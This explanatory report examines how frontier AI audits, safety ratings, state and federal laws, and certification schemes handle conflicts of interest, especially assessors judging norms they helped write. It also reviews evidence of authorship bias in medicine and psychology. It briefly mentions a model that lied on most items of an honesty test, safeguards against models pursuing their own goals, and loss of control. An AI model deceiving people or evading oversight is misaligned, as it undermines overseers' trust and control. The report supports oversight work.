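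SaferAI's company ratings are narrow at least partly because the frameworks are also narrow, since they started as policies on catastrophic risk. Safety and ethics researchers rarely work together, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the ratings' focus, because SaferAI's staff work on broader harms when the norm includes them. The European standard that Gealy is helping to lead, for example, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, as StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* describes.

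The *AI Safety Index* covers more present harms, and its latest edition added indicators for serious incidents and military use. Its reviewers still thought this was too little. One called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and another described the companies' focus as "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The institute lists self-harm, wrongful deaths, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental costs among the harms that its benchmarks may understate. Jobs appear in neither the indicators nor this list, so they are more likely to be a true blind spot than the harms the institute has noticed and postponed.

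The last row of the table is relevant to overlap because the institute's survey now asks companies about their outside evaluators' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependency. These questions are sensible, but they could miss an evaluator who had helped write the company's safety framework without pay. Trager and his fellow reviewers would then grade the independence of external tests without knowing about the self-review threat.

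### Checking the scores against conduct

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether AI companies keep or change their safety commitments. It has no known part in drafting the frameworks it monitors, so its record is a useful check from outside the drafting groups. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes four cases:

- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the first model that it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against a model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that can also act autonomously for long periods.
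- Google released an update that raised a model's score on a reasoning benchmark to 84.6%, from 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first pointed to those for the older model. It later said that it had carried out additional ones.
- xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model for coding.
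- Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. It had also written a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53.

Raters with a role in norms noticed some of the same problems, so their involvement evidently did not stop them from criticising companies' retreat from safety commitments. SaferAI recorded how xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks in 2025. DeepMind, for example, removed a figure for how much AI would have to speed up research before extra precautions applied. The *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios made this finding the focus of *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

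The raters were less able to judge conduct. SaferAI gave xAI 50% for its policy on halting development, tying the highest mark, although it criticised the policy's hedged wording. xAI released the coding model only a week after publishing the framework containing that policy. SaferAI's criteria reward firm numerical limits, but a limit has little effect if the company can decide afterwards which models it covers.

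Anthropic's first-place score of 34% has a similar problem. SaferAI scored the company's voluntary policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, because it was more comprehensive than the document written for SB 53. According to Gallagher, however, the policy's detailed commitments were not legally binding, and the SB 53 document, which was binding, was vague. Gallagher also argues that an auditor who checked the company against the SB 53 document would probably pass it, because the document requires so little.

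The Midas Project's record has its own bias toward failures, so it can't show what share of commitments companies keep. It also relies on the group's reading of disputed wording, and OpenAI and xAI both rejected that reading. The xAI case is the strongest because the rule contained a number and the model exceeded it. The OpenAI case depends more on interpretation, and someone who drafted the clause might be able to settle what it meant.

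*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on the eight commitments that developers made to the American government in 2023, counting successes as well as failures. It credits only five of the 16 with reporting safety evaluations. The companies that did best had mostly signed early and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Companies that were involved early may have taken the commitments more seriously, or the commitments may have described what the largest developers were already doing.

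No rater has yet done a comparable industry-wide check for safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues say external compliance assessments are scarce partly because the frameworks are new, companies publish little information, and standardised audits are lacking.

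## Laws, agreements and certification schemes: who sets the standard and who picks the assessor

External checks on whether AI developers follow their safety frameworks are still rare, but several arrangements from 2026 would make them routine. In September six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. Illinois passed a law requiring yearly audits from 2028. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license private organisations that verify developers' safety work. Companies that sell AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, can already seek certification against a commercial standard, AIUC-1.

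These arrangements can be compared by who writes the standard, who chooses the assessor, who pays, and who checks the assessor. Whoever checks the assessor could detect both authorship overlap and financial pressure, if they look for them.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | The company | The company | Nobody outside the company |
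| Illinois audit law | The company, on subjects that the law lists | The company | The company | Nobody licenses auditors, but the state receives a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | The company, above a federal minimum | The company | The company | Nobody licenses auditors, but the federal government receives a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | Congress sets a goal and the verifier proposes the tests | The company, from a licensed pool | The company | The Commerce Department |
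| AIUC-1 with an accountant's examination | AIUC and the American accountants' institute | The client | The client | AIUC and the accounting profession |

In every row, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. The arrangements differ mainly in how much of the standard the assessor writes and in whether anyone can remove a bad assessor.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

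1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

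The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

The White House published deadlines on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

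The order of these dates could create overlap. An auditor may start work a month before the company settles its minimum standards, and the company may well ask for advice on the draft. An experienced auditor could improve the standards by spotting requirements that nobody could check, but would then assess controls against standards it had helped to write.

Desai (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Schellman CEO*. She points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls under review. She also warns that customers may read a favourable report as a general endorsement when major risks fell outside its scope. These last two concerns correspond to the self-review threat and to blind spots, respectively.

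Desai runs Schellman, the audit firm that certified Anthropic's AI management system, and she discloses in her article that Schellman sells the services she discusses. Her interest has little bearing on whether the accord defines independence, but it matters more for her proposed solution, which includes minimum qualifications, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Established audit firms could meet those conditions more easily than a research non-profit. Desai accepts that assurance professionals need help from technical evaluators, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

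The phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets companies choose very different kinds of assessment. OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as fulfilling the accord, although they are examining particular tests and training runs rather than auditing the whole company. Another signatory could hire an accounting firm to check its paperwork, and both companies would have met the deadline.

### Illinois and the other states

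Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law goes further than those of the other two states by requiring a yearly independent audit. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

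The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not define "independent" separately. It sets these conditions for the auditor:

- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
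- The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.
- The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Its report must name the people involved, describe its procedures for managing conflicts and list any conflicts those people have. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

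These conditions cover financial ties but not authorship. Suppose a consultancy helps a developer write its safety framework in 2027 and audits compliance with it in 2028. The consultancy owns no part of the developer, and its earlier fee did not depend on the audit. A strict reader might treat a continuing consulting contract as a financial interest, but a finished contract would be harder to treat that way, and unpaid advice harder still. The auditor might list the earlier work as a conflict, but the law refers to the conflicts of "personnel", so a firm could leave out drafting by colleagues who are not on the audit team.

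Overlap could also enter the law indirectly, through the words "best practices". AI safety does not yet have an equivalent of financial auditing standards, so an auditor will have to look elsewhere for an accepted method. One candidate is AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard on independence. If auditors and the state came to treat AEF-1 as best practice, METR and Transluce would have helped to write rules that an Illinois auditor must follow, and either could apply to be that auditor. The law also requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which could include METR's list of common elements.

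An Illinois audit is mostly a compliance review. The developer writes the framework, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow that framework. The auditor may recommend better compliance procedures, but nobody has to judge whether the framework would keep a dangerous model under control. A vague framework therefore makes the audit easier to pass, whoever carries it out.

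The framework need only cover catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, certain crimes by an unsupervised model, or loss of control. Because the legislature set this scope, an Illinois auditor could do excellent work without considering discrimination or emotional dependence on chatbots.

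The supply of auditors is another difficulty. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the law lets them contract for technical expertise, which would allow the joint teams of accountants and AI specialists that Homewood and colleagues suggested. But the best-prepared candidates are likely to come from organisations that already advise developers on safety frameworks.

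Other states have started with the assessors. Virginia directed a state commission to study how to license independent verification organisations, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition, which campaigns for AI transparency and offered input on the wording of the Illinois bill, also describes a Californian measure, AB 1405, that creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering audits. The registry would reveal overlap only if auditors had to state which norms they had helped to write.

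The status of a second Californian bill, SB 813, is unclear. The Coalition lists it as enacted and says it asks a state agency to convene stakeholder groups on standards for verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill, which would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, failed. The two descriptions may refer to different versions. If California does convene such groups, prospective verifiers will be obvious members, and they would help write the rules for their own trade.

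Connecticut's 2026 law lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verification organisations in a multi-year pilot. Their certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. With so few verifiers, a rule barring those who write AI norms could exclude a large share of them.

### Licensed verifiers and the case for letting them write the tests

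The Connecticut pilot draws on an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, calls regulatory markets. The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which work out the detailed rules and compete for clients. The government holds the regulators accountable for results. Hadfield developed an early version of the idea with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

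She argues that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that any rules they set in advance may be out of date within months. Private verifiers work closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. On this view, the overlap between writing and assessing is intentional. The organisation that examines the systems should also write the detailed tests, because it is the first to learn when a test has stopped working.

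Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has argued for a version he likens to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation. Ball and Bri Treece of Fathom also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act because it sets one public standard, licenses competing verifiers and does not fix a single testing method in law.

That bill grew out of a discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Both versions let an applicant propose its own tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, the process would work as follows:

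1. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department writes rules for licensing verifiers and sets minimum requirements for developers' frameworks.
2. An applicant submits a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it wants to use, and explains how it will keep them current.
3. The under secretary grants a licence after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.
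4. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, hires a licensed verifier.
5. The verifier reports at least every six months, sending its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time.
6. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough.

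Congress would set the overall goal, which is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In rough terms, a model passes if

anticipated benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of the harm

This leaves most of the decision to whoever estimates the numbers. For example, a hypothetical model might have benefits worth $5 billion a year and carry a risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year calculates an expected annual loss of $100 million and passes the model. Another who puts it at 1 in 100 calculates a loss of $10 billion and fails it. In practice, the verifier's methods for estimating these numbers would be the standard.

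How much overlap this creates depends on the under secretary. If officials write detailed minimum requirements and send back weak plans, the verifier applies a public standard with some discretion. But if they approve whatever a respected applicant proposes, the verifier writes the test, runs it and interprets the result. Kalkar and colleagues' principle that rule-setters should not apply the rules was meant for such verifiers, and the second arrangement would clearly breach it.

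The verifier's recommendations create a second self-review threat. Where the verifier finds a deficiency in a developer's framework, it must suggest changes, and six months later it may assess a framework that contains them. Auditors in many fields also check improvements they recommended. But a licensed verifier would be judging whether the framework is adequate, and it would be awkward to admit that its own suggestion had failed.

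The June draft had one licensed verifier check that a developer followed its framework and judge whether the framework was good enough. The July bill separates these jobs. Any competent third party could carry out the yearly compliance audit, under conditions on financial interests that closely match those in Illinois, but only a licensed verifier could judge whether the framework was adequate. This makes it easier to use different organisations for the two jobs, though the bill does not require it. The licensed verifier would still judge adequacy, which is the work where authorship is most likely to cause blind spots.

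AI Frontiers objects mainly to developers choosing and paying their verifiers. Competition improves quality when customers want quality, but a developer may want a quick and favourable report. A strict verifier could lose clients to a lenient one, even if both began with good intentions.

The bill has several defences against this. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack acceptable protection. On its own this is a weak deterrent because serious failures may be rare. If such a failure had a 2% chance each year of exposing a lax verifier, the verifier could expect to stay in business for about 50 years. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment that tries to reproduce a verifier's findings, which is more promising because it can expose poor work before anyone is hurt. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal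 programmes for Congress, would also report each year on how independent the verifiers are.

Under the July bill, a verifier keeps its licence after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. The June draft had no such exception. The exception is fair to careful verifiers, but it also gives them a reason to report every conceivable weakness, which could make assessments more severe. Both versions protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they commit wilful misconduct. Small organisations might refuse the work without this protection, but it also removes a financial reason to be careful.

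Neither version requires officials to ask whether an applicant helped write the norms it will apply. Both require independence from the AI industry, but a non-profit that designed half the industry's safety frameworks without payment could plausibly meet that condition. The under secretary could add the question when writing the conflict-of-interest rules.

The bill may not become law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). If it passes, it would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers for auditing, transparency about catastrophic risk and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets, so the bill could block the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

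### AIUC-1

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, drafted the AIUC-1 standard with outside contributors from security, law and academia. The standard covers the reliability and security of agents that businesses buy, such as customer service systems, so it has little to do with how a frontier developer trains its models.

Audit firms approved by AIUC examine clients against the standard. Schellman is one of them, which is relevant to Desai's article because she calls a new product based on AIUC-1 a promising step. AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, offer the product jointly. It combines AIUC-1 certification, quarterly technical tests of the agents, and a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on how well a company protects its customers' data.

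In both halves of this offering, the body that writes the standard has ties to the firms that assess against it. AIUC writes its standard and approves the assessors. The AICPA publishes the SOC 2 criteria, and accounting firms whose staff belong to the institute sell the examinations. But the firm that examines a client is separate from AIUC, so the overlap is less direct than when an evaluator fills in a checklist it helped to write.

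The main weakness of AIUC-1 is that the company that sets the standard also approves its auditors. An audit firm that concluded the standard was missing something important would be criticising the company that approves it. AIUC-1 would be stronger if a separate accreditation body approved its auditors, as with the ISO standards.

AIUC's insurance business could make it stricter, because an insurer that keeps losing money on claims for losses caused by certified agents will want a tougher standard. This incentive is strongest when AIUC or its insurance partners bear a large share of the losses, and weaker if AIUC earns most of its money from selling certificates and policies while others carry the risk.

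Rajiv Dattani and Cristian Trout of AIUC helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends an accreditation programme for auditors. It also recommends that governments clarify how insurance covers AI risks. Both proposals could bring AIUC business, though they are also reasonable.

### What "Frontier AI Auditing" would require

Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed rules for auditors of frontier developers. They want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. This list is broader than the one in the Illinois law. Auditors would check a company against its own policies, relevant laws and industry best practices, and would keep watching for changes that made their conclusions out of date.

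Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information and examine the organisation more broadly. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

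Their independence rules first cover financial ties. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. They don't propose a complete ban on equity because many AI experts own shares in these companies and former employees of private firms may struggle to sell theirs. Payment should not depend on the findings, and an audit firm should not rely too heavily on one client.

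Other professions often limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. That limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI. If a firm audited only the six companies that signed the White House accord, and each paid the same, each would supply about 17% of its income. Taking on other kinds of clients would lower that share, but it would favour large accounting firms over specialists. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, and they want progress by the end of 2026 on payment models that don't make auditors directly dependent on the companies they audit.

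None of these financial rules would prevent an assessor from assessing norms it wrote. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it could satisfy all of the rules while assessing a type of policy it had invented.

Two of the other rules come closer. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing and services such as consulting. Under a strict version of this rule, SaferAI, which co-wrote G42's safety framework, could not also audit G42. The rule would not apply to a code of practice or a technical standard, because no single client commissions the work. Brundage and colleagues would also require disclosure of "advisory ties", which should reveal unpaid help with a company's framework but might miss work on a government committee.

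Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. Holden Karnofsky, for example, would have to wait after leaving Anthropic before joining a team that audited it. METR staff who never worked for Anthropic would not have to wait, even if they had helped to develop responsible scaling policies. Brundage and colleagues do not propose a cooling-off period for people who write norms, which would have to start when someone finishes drafting a norm.

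Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria for success, rather than just check the ones a company has chosen. This is a good defence against developers that design easy tests for themselves. But it could even increase overlap, because it gives auditors a larger part in writing the standard, and some will have published the methods they select. Brundage and colleagues would balance this freedom with predefined criteria and outside oversight of auditors' methods.

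They also suggest that auditors register their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they see any results. This would prevent an auditor who helped write the framework from quietly applying a stricter reading because they regretted a compromise in the wording, or lowering the pass mark because they wanted the framework to succeed. Registration would not correct for questions the auditor overlooked.

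### Standards boards, a clearinghouse and insurance

In American accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets rules for auditors and inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They hope that, until such a board exists, investors, insurers and customers will press companies to use credible auditors.

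A board would write rules like AEF-1 in place of the organisations that must follow them. Whether this reduced overlap would depend on who sat on the board, since current evaluators would still be setting rules for their own work. The law that created the accounting board allowed only two of its five members to be accountants, and a similar limit on evaluators would suit an AI board.

A board that writes rules for auditing does not necessarily write the rules that developers must follow. METR could still help invent a type of safety framework and then assess companies' use of it, unless the board specifically prohibited this. A board could also require auditors to disclose which norms they had worked on. Its inspectors could then compare audits by people who had worked on the norms with audits by people who had not, which would provide evidence that nobody has today.

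The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. Congress would create a clearinghouse, overseen by the government, to accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The memo overstates the problem in saying that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select, because the British institute and independent raters also assess developers. But its criticism applies to all the arrangements in the table above.

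Pooled fees and neutral assignment would deal with the payment problem well, because an auditor would have no reason to please a company that could neither hire nor dismiss it. A common fund alone would be less thorough, since developers could still choose their auditors. The main weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so a company that disliked its auditor might leave. A legal duty to take part would prevent that.

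The clearinghouse would be well placed to prevent authorship overlap, because it would know each auditor's record and could assign someone else. The Federation's stated concern, however, is conflicts between developers and auditing firms. A clearinghouse that checked only for those could assign a framework's co-author to assess that framework, as long as no money had changed hands between the developer and the auditor. It would need a separate rule against such assignments. The clearinghouse could also face political pressure. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and partly for that reason it recommends that private auditors do the technical work.

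AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks loses its own capital, so it has a reason to be strict and to replace lenient assessors, including those who are lenient out of loyalty to a framework they wrote. But an insurer cannot lose more than it has, so this incentive is weaker for the largest catastrophes. It also has little reason to look for harms that its policies exclude.

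| Remedy | Effect on financial pressure | Effect on authorship overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on equity and on income from one client | Direct | None |
| Separation of auditing from consulting | Direct | Prevents it for frameworks written for a client, but not for codes or standards |
| Cooling-off period between developers and auditors | Reduces the pull of past and future jobs | Covers only authors who worked for the developer |
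| Registering criteria before the audit | None | Limits lenient or severe readings, but not blind spots |
| Audit standards board | Depends on its rules | Stops auditors writing their own rules, if most members are not auditors |
| Clearinghouse that assigns auditors | Direct | Could prevent it, if authorship counts as a conflict |
| Mandatory insurance | Makes lenient assessment costly to the insurer | Discourages leniency, but not blind spots about uninsured harms |

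A simple rule on authorship overlap could require assessors to publish a list of the norms their organisations helped write. It could also allow people who drafted a provision to advise on it, but not to decide whether a company had complied with it. The six companies hiring auditors this month could put this rule in their contracts without waiting for Congress.

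## Medicine and psychology: measured bias when authors assess their own work

A rule that lets drafters advise but not decide excludes some of the best-informed people from the decision. It is justified only if authorship changes how people judge their own work. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI norms, but psychologists and medical researchers have measured it in people who test their own tools, run trials of their own therapies and grade their own papers.

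### Designers testing their own tools

Psychiatric hospitals and prisons use violence-risk tools to estimate who is likely to harm others. An actuarial tool adds up a fixed set of weighted factors. A structured-judgement tool gives a clinician a list of factors to consider before deciding whether the risk is low, moderate or high. Researchers test both kinds by rating a group of people and checking who later offended.

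Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, gathered 83 studies of nine common tools, covering 30,165 people. They carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, and compared studies that a tool's designer had co-written with the rest. Their measure of accuracy was

diagnostic odds ratio = odds that the tool flags a person who offends ÷ odds that it flags a person who does not

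A tool that predicts no better than chance has a ratio of 1. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in the independent ones (2.45 to 3.88). If a tool wrongly flagged a third of the people who never offend, it would correctly flag about 76% of those who do offend at a ratio of 6.22, and about 61% at a ratio of 3.08.

A designer or translator of the tool co-wrote 25 of the 83 studies. None of the 25 disclosed this as a conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked authors to disclose conflicts.

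The table shows how the gap changes depending on which studies are included. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if authorship made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Studies compared | Ratio with a designer as author | Ratio without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.22 | 3.08 | 0.02 |
| All, counting translators as designers | 4.45 | 3.04 | 0.13 |
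| Actuarial tools only | 5.38 | 2.56 | 0.11 |
| Structured-judgement tools only | 8.60 | 5.07 | 0.26 |
| Journal articles only | 6.13 | 3.09 | 0.04 |
| Theses, reports and conference papers only | 8.73 | 3.07 | 0.34 |

Designers may get better results without being biased, because they know the manual, train the raters carefully and don't improvise. Singh and colleagues found that neither training nor agreement between raters accounted for the gap. However, only 37 of the 104 groups of people in their data came with a report that the raters had been trained, and they acknowledge that they lacked the details to examine the question systematically. The designers' results were also very consistent, while the independent results varied widely, as one would expect if some independent teams followed the manual and others did not.

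Designers may also leave disappointing results unpublished, which would make their published results higher and more consistent. The gap was statistically significant only in journal articles, but this is weak support for the idea because designers contributed just two unpublished samples, and their tools did even better in those.

The two groups also tested different tools. Designers contributed no samples for three of the nine tools, and those three account for 37 of the 92 independent samples. One of them, the Psychopathy Checklist, began as a measure of personality rather than a way to predict violence. Half of the designers' samples used structured judgement, against 28% of the independent ones, and in the independent samples those tools were more accurate than actuarial ones. The twofold gap therefore probably overstates the effect of authorship. Within each type of tool, designers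 still got better results, but there were too few of their studies to rule out chance. The gap also became unclear when Singh and colleagues counted moderate-risk people as unflagged.

Earlier reviews disagreed about whether the effect existed. Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini found it in 2008 for three actuarial tools. The designers of two of those tools then reanalysed the evidence and reported similar accuracy whoever did the testing. A master's thesis supervised by designers of other tools also found no difference. Singh and colleagues criticise the statistics in both the reanalysis and the thesis. But the reanalysis also corrected real faults by adding unpublished studies and no longer counting the same people twice.

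### Researchers testing their preferred therapies

Many psychotherapy researchers run trials of treatments they invented or teach. Researcher allegiance is a researcher's belief that a particular therapy is superior. Reviewers usually infer it from what the researcher has developed, taught or argued in print. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite an early estimate that allegiance explained 69% of the variation in outcomes, which led to it being called a "wild card".

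Later estimates are much lower. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, pooled 30 meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and outcome, which means allegiance accounts for about 7% of the variation in outcomes. They call the effect moderate. They also found that the size of the correlation depended on whether each meta-analysis's authors believed in allegiance bias, so researchers who study this bias may have it too.

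Allegiance could correlate with results without distorting them. Researchers may prefer a therapy because earlier trials found that it worked better, in which case the therapy's quality would explain both the preference and the outcome. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested this using 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, which seem to work equally well. If allegiance merely reflected which therapy was better, it should have been unrelated to outcomes in these comparisons, but it explained 12% of the variation. This is good evidence against that explanation, though the comparisons came from only 20 studies, and therapies that are equal on average may still differ for particular groups of patients.

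Researchers can get a favourable result for one therapy by giving its rival a poor trial. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (Munder, Gerger and colleagues, 2011) examined 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress. Researchers' allegiance to a therapy was more strongly related to outcome where the trial's methods were weak. Part of the effect came from differences in how well conceived the two treatments were, which suggests that some researchers compared their preferred therapy with an inferior version of the alternative. This may have been unintentional, since a researcher who finds one therapy more interesting may put more thought into it.

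Weak rival therapies cannot fully explain the effect, however. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, examined 240 trials that compared a therapy with controls such as waiting lists and usual care, excluding trials that compared therapies with each other. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as high when a researcher had an allegiance to it (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). It was 2.39 times as high when a researcher had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists (1.15 to 4.99).

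Suppose a third of patients recover without treatment and half recover with a therapy in trials by neutral researchers. By these figures, trials by researchers with an allegiance would report about 57% recovering, and trials by developers who also trained or supervised the therapists would report about 71%. The last figure is very uncertain because it comes from only six of the 30 meta-analyses that Dragioti and colleagues used. In 12 of the 30, the difference was reversed.

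The effect appeared only in trials where nobody had checked that therapists delivered the treatment as intended. Without such a check the ratio was 1.54, and with one it was 0.99, which means no effect. A check might stop a biased researcher from tilting the trial. It might also bring neutral teams up to the developers' standard, which would mean the developers' advantage came from skill. The two confidence intervals overlap a lot, so the difference could also be due to chance.

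Psychologists have suggested remedies that keep researchers who favour a particular therapy involved. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a recent meta-analysis, describes trials in which supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side, so that neither therapy gets a half-hearted test. It also cites evidence that researchers who recognise and accept their allegiance may be less affected by it.

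### Judging the same evidence

The people in these studies both produced and interpreted the evidence, whereas an AI assessor reviewing a company's report often has to judge the strength of evidence supplied mostly by the company. Panagiotou and Ioannidis (2012) came closer to this situation by showing the same meta-analysis to 16 researchers who had written studies on the subject and 20 methodologists, who specialise in research methods. The meta-analysis covered a possible link between prostate cancer and IGF-1, a growth hormone, and the studies in it had conflicting results.

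Authors who had published more on IGF-1, or whose own results had been statistically significant, interpreted the evidence more favourably than the methodologists did. Careful use of a tool can't explain this, since everybody saw the same results. Expertise might, because the authors may have known biological reasons to expect a link, or which of the conflicting studies deserved more trust. The study had 36 participants and no agreed right answer, so it can show that the groups read the evidence differently but not which group read it better.

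A 1977 experiment by Michael Mahoney gives stronger evidence that prior views can affect judgement. He gave journal reviewers invented psychology papers with differing results, and the reviewers' ratings depended strongly on whether the results fitted their own theoretical perspective. Because Mahoney had made up the results, the reviewers could not have been responding to real differences in the quality of the research.

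People also seem to grade their own papers generously. A systematic review collects and weighs the research on a question, and an overview does the same for systematic reviews. In *Quality ratings of reviews in overviews*, Pieper, Waltering and colleagues (2018) studied overviews whose authors had co-written some of the reviews they rated. In 11 of 14 overviews, reviews that shared an author with the overview scored higher on average than the others. The average gap was 0.58 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.90), but when Pieper and colleagues left out six overviews with skewed scores, it fell to 0.34 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

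The gap was larger where raters had more discretion. On a checklist of 11 yes-or-no items, reviews with a shared author scored about one point higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. On a 1-to-7 scale of overall impression, such reviews scored about two points higher. Only five or six overviews used each scale, so this pattern needs confirming, but it is what one would expect if personal involvement matters most when the criteria are loose.

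Pieper and colleagues list several innocent explanations. People who write overviews tend to be skilled reviewers, so their own reviews may deserve better marks. Reviews are also generally better if they are newer or published by Cochrane, a non-profit network that produces reviews of medical research. Having outsiders regrade the reviews without knowing who wrote them would test these explanations, but Pieper and colleagues did not do this.

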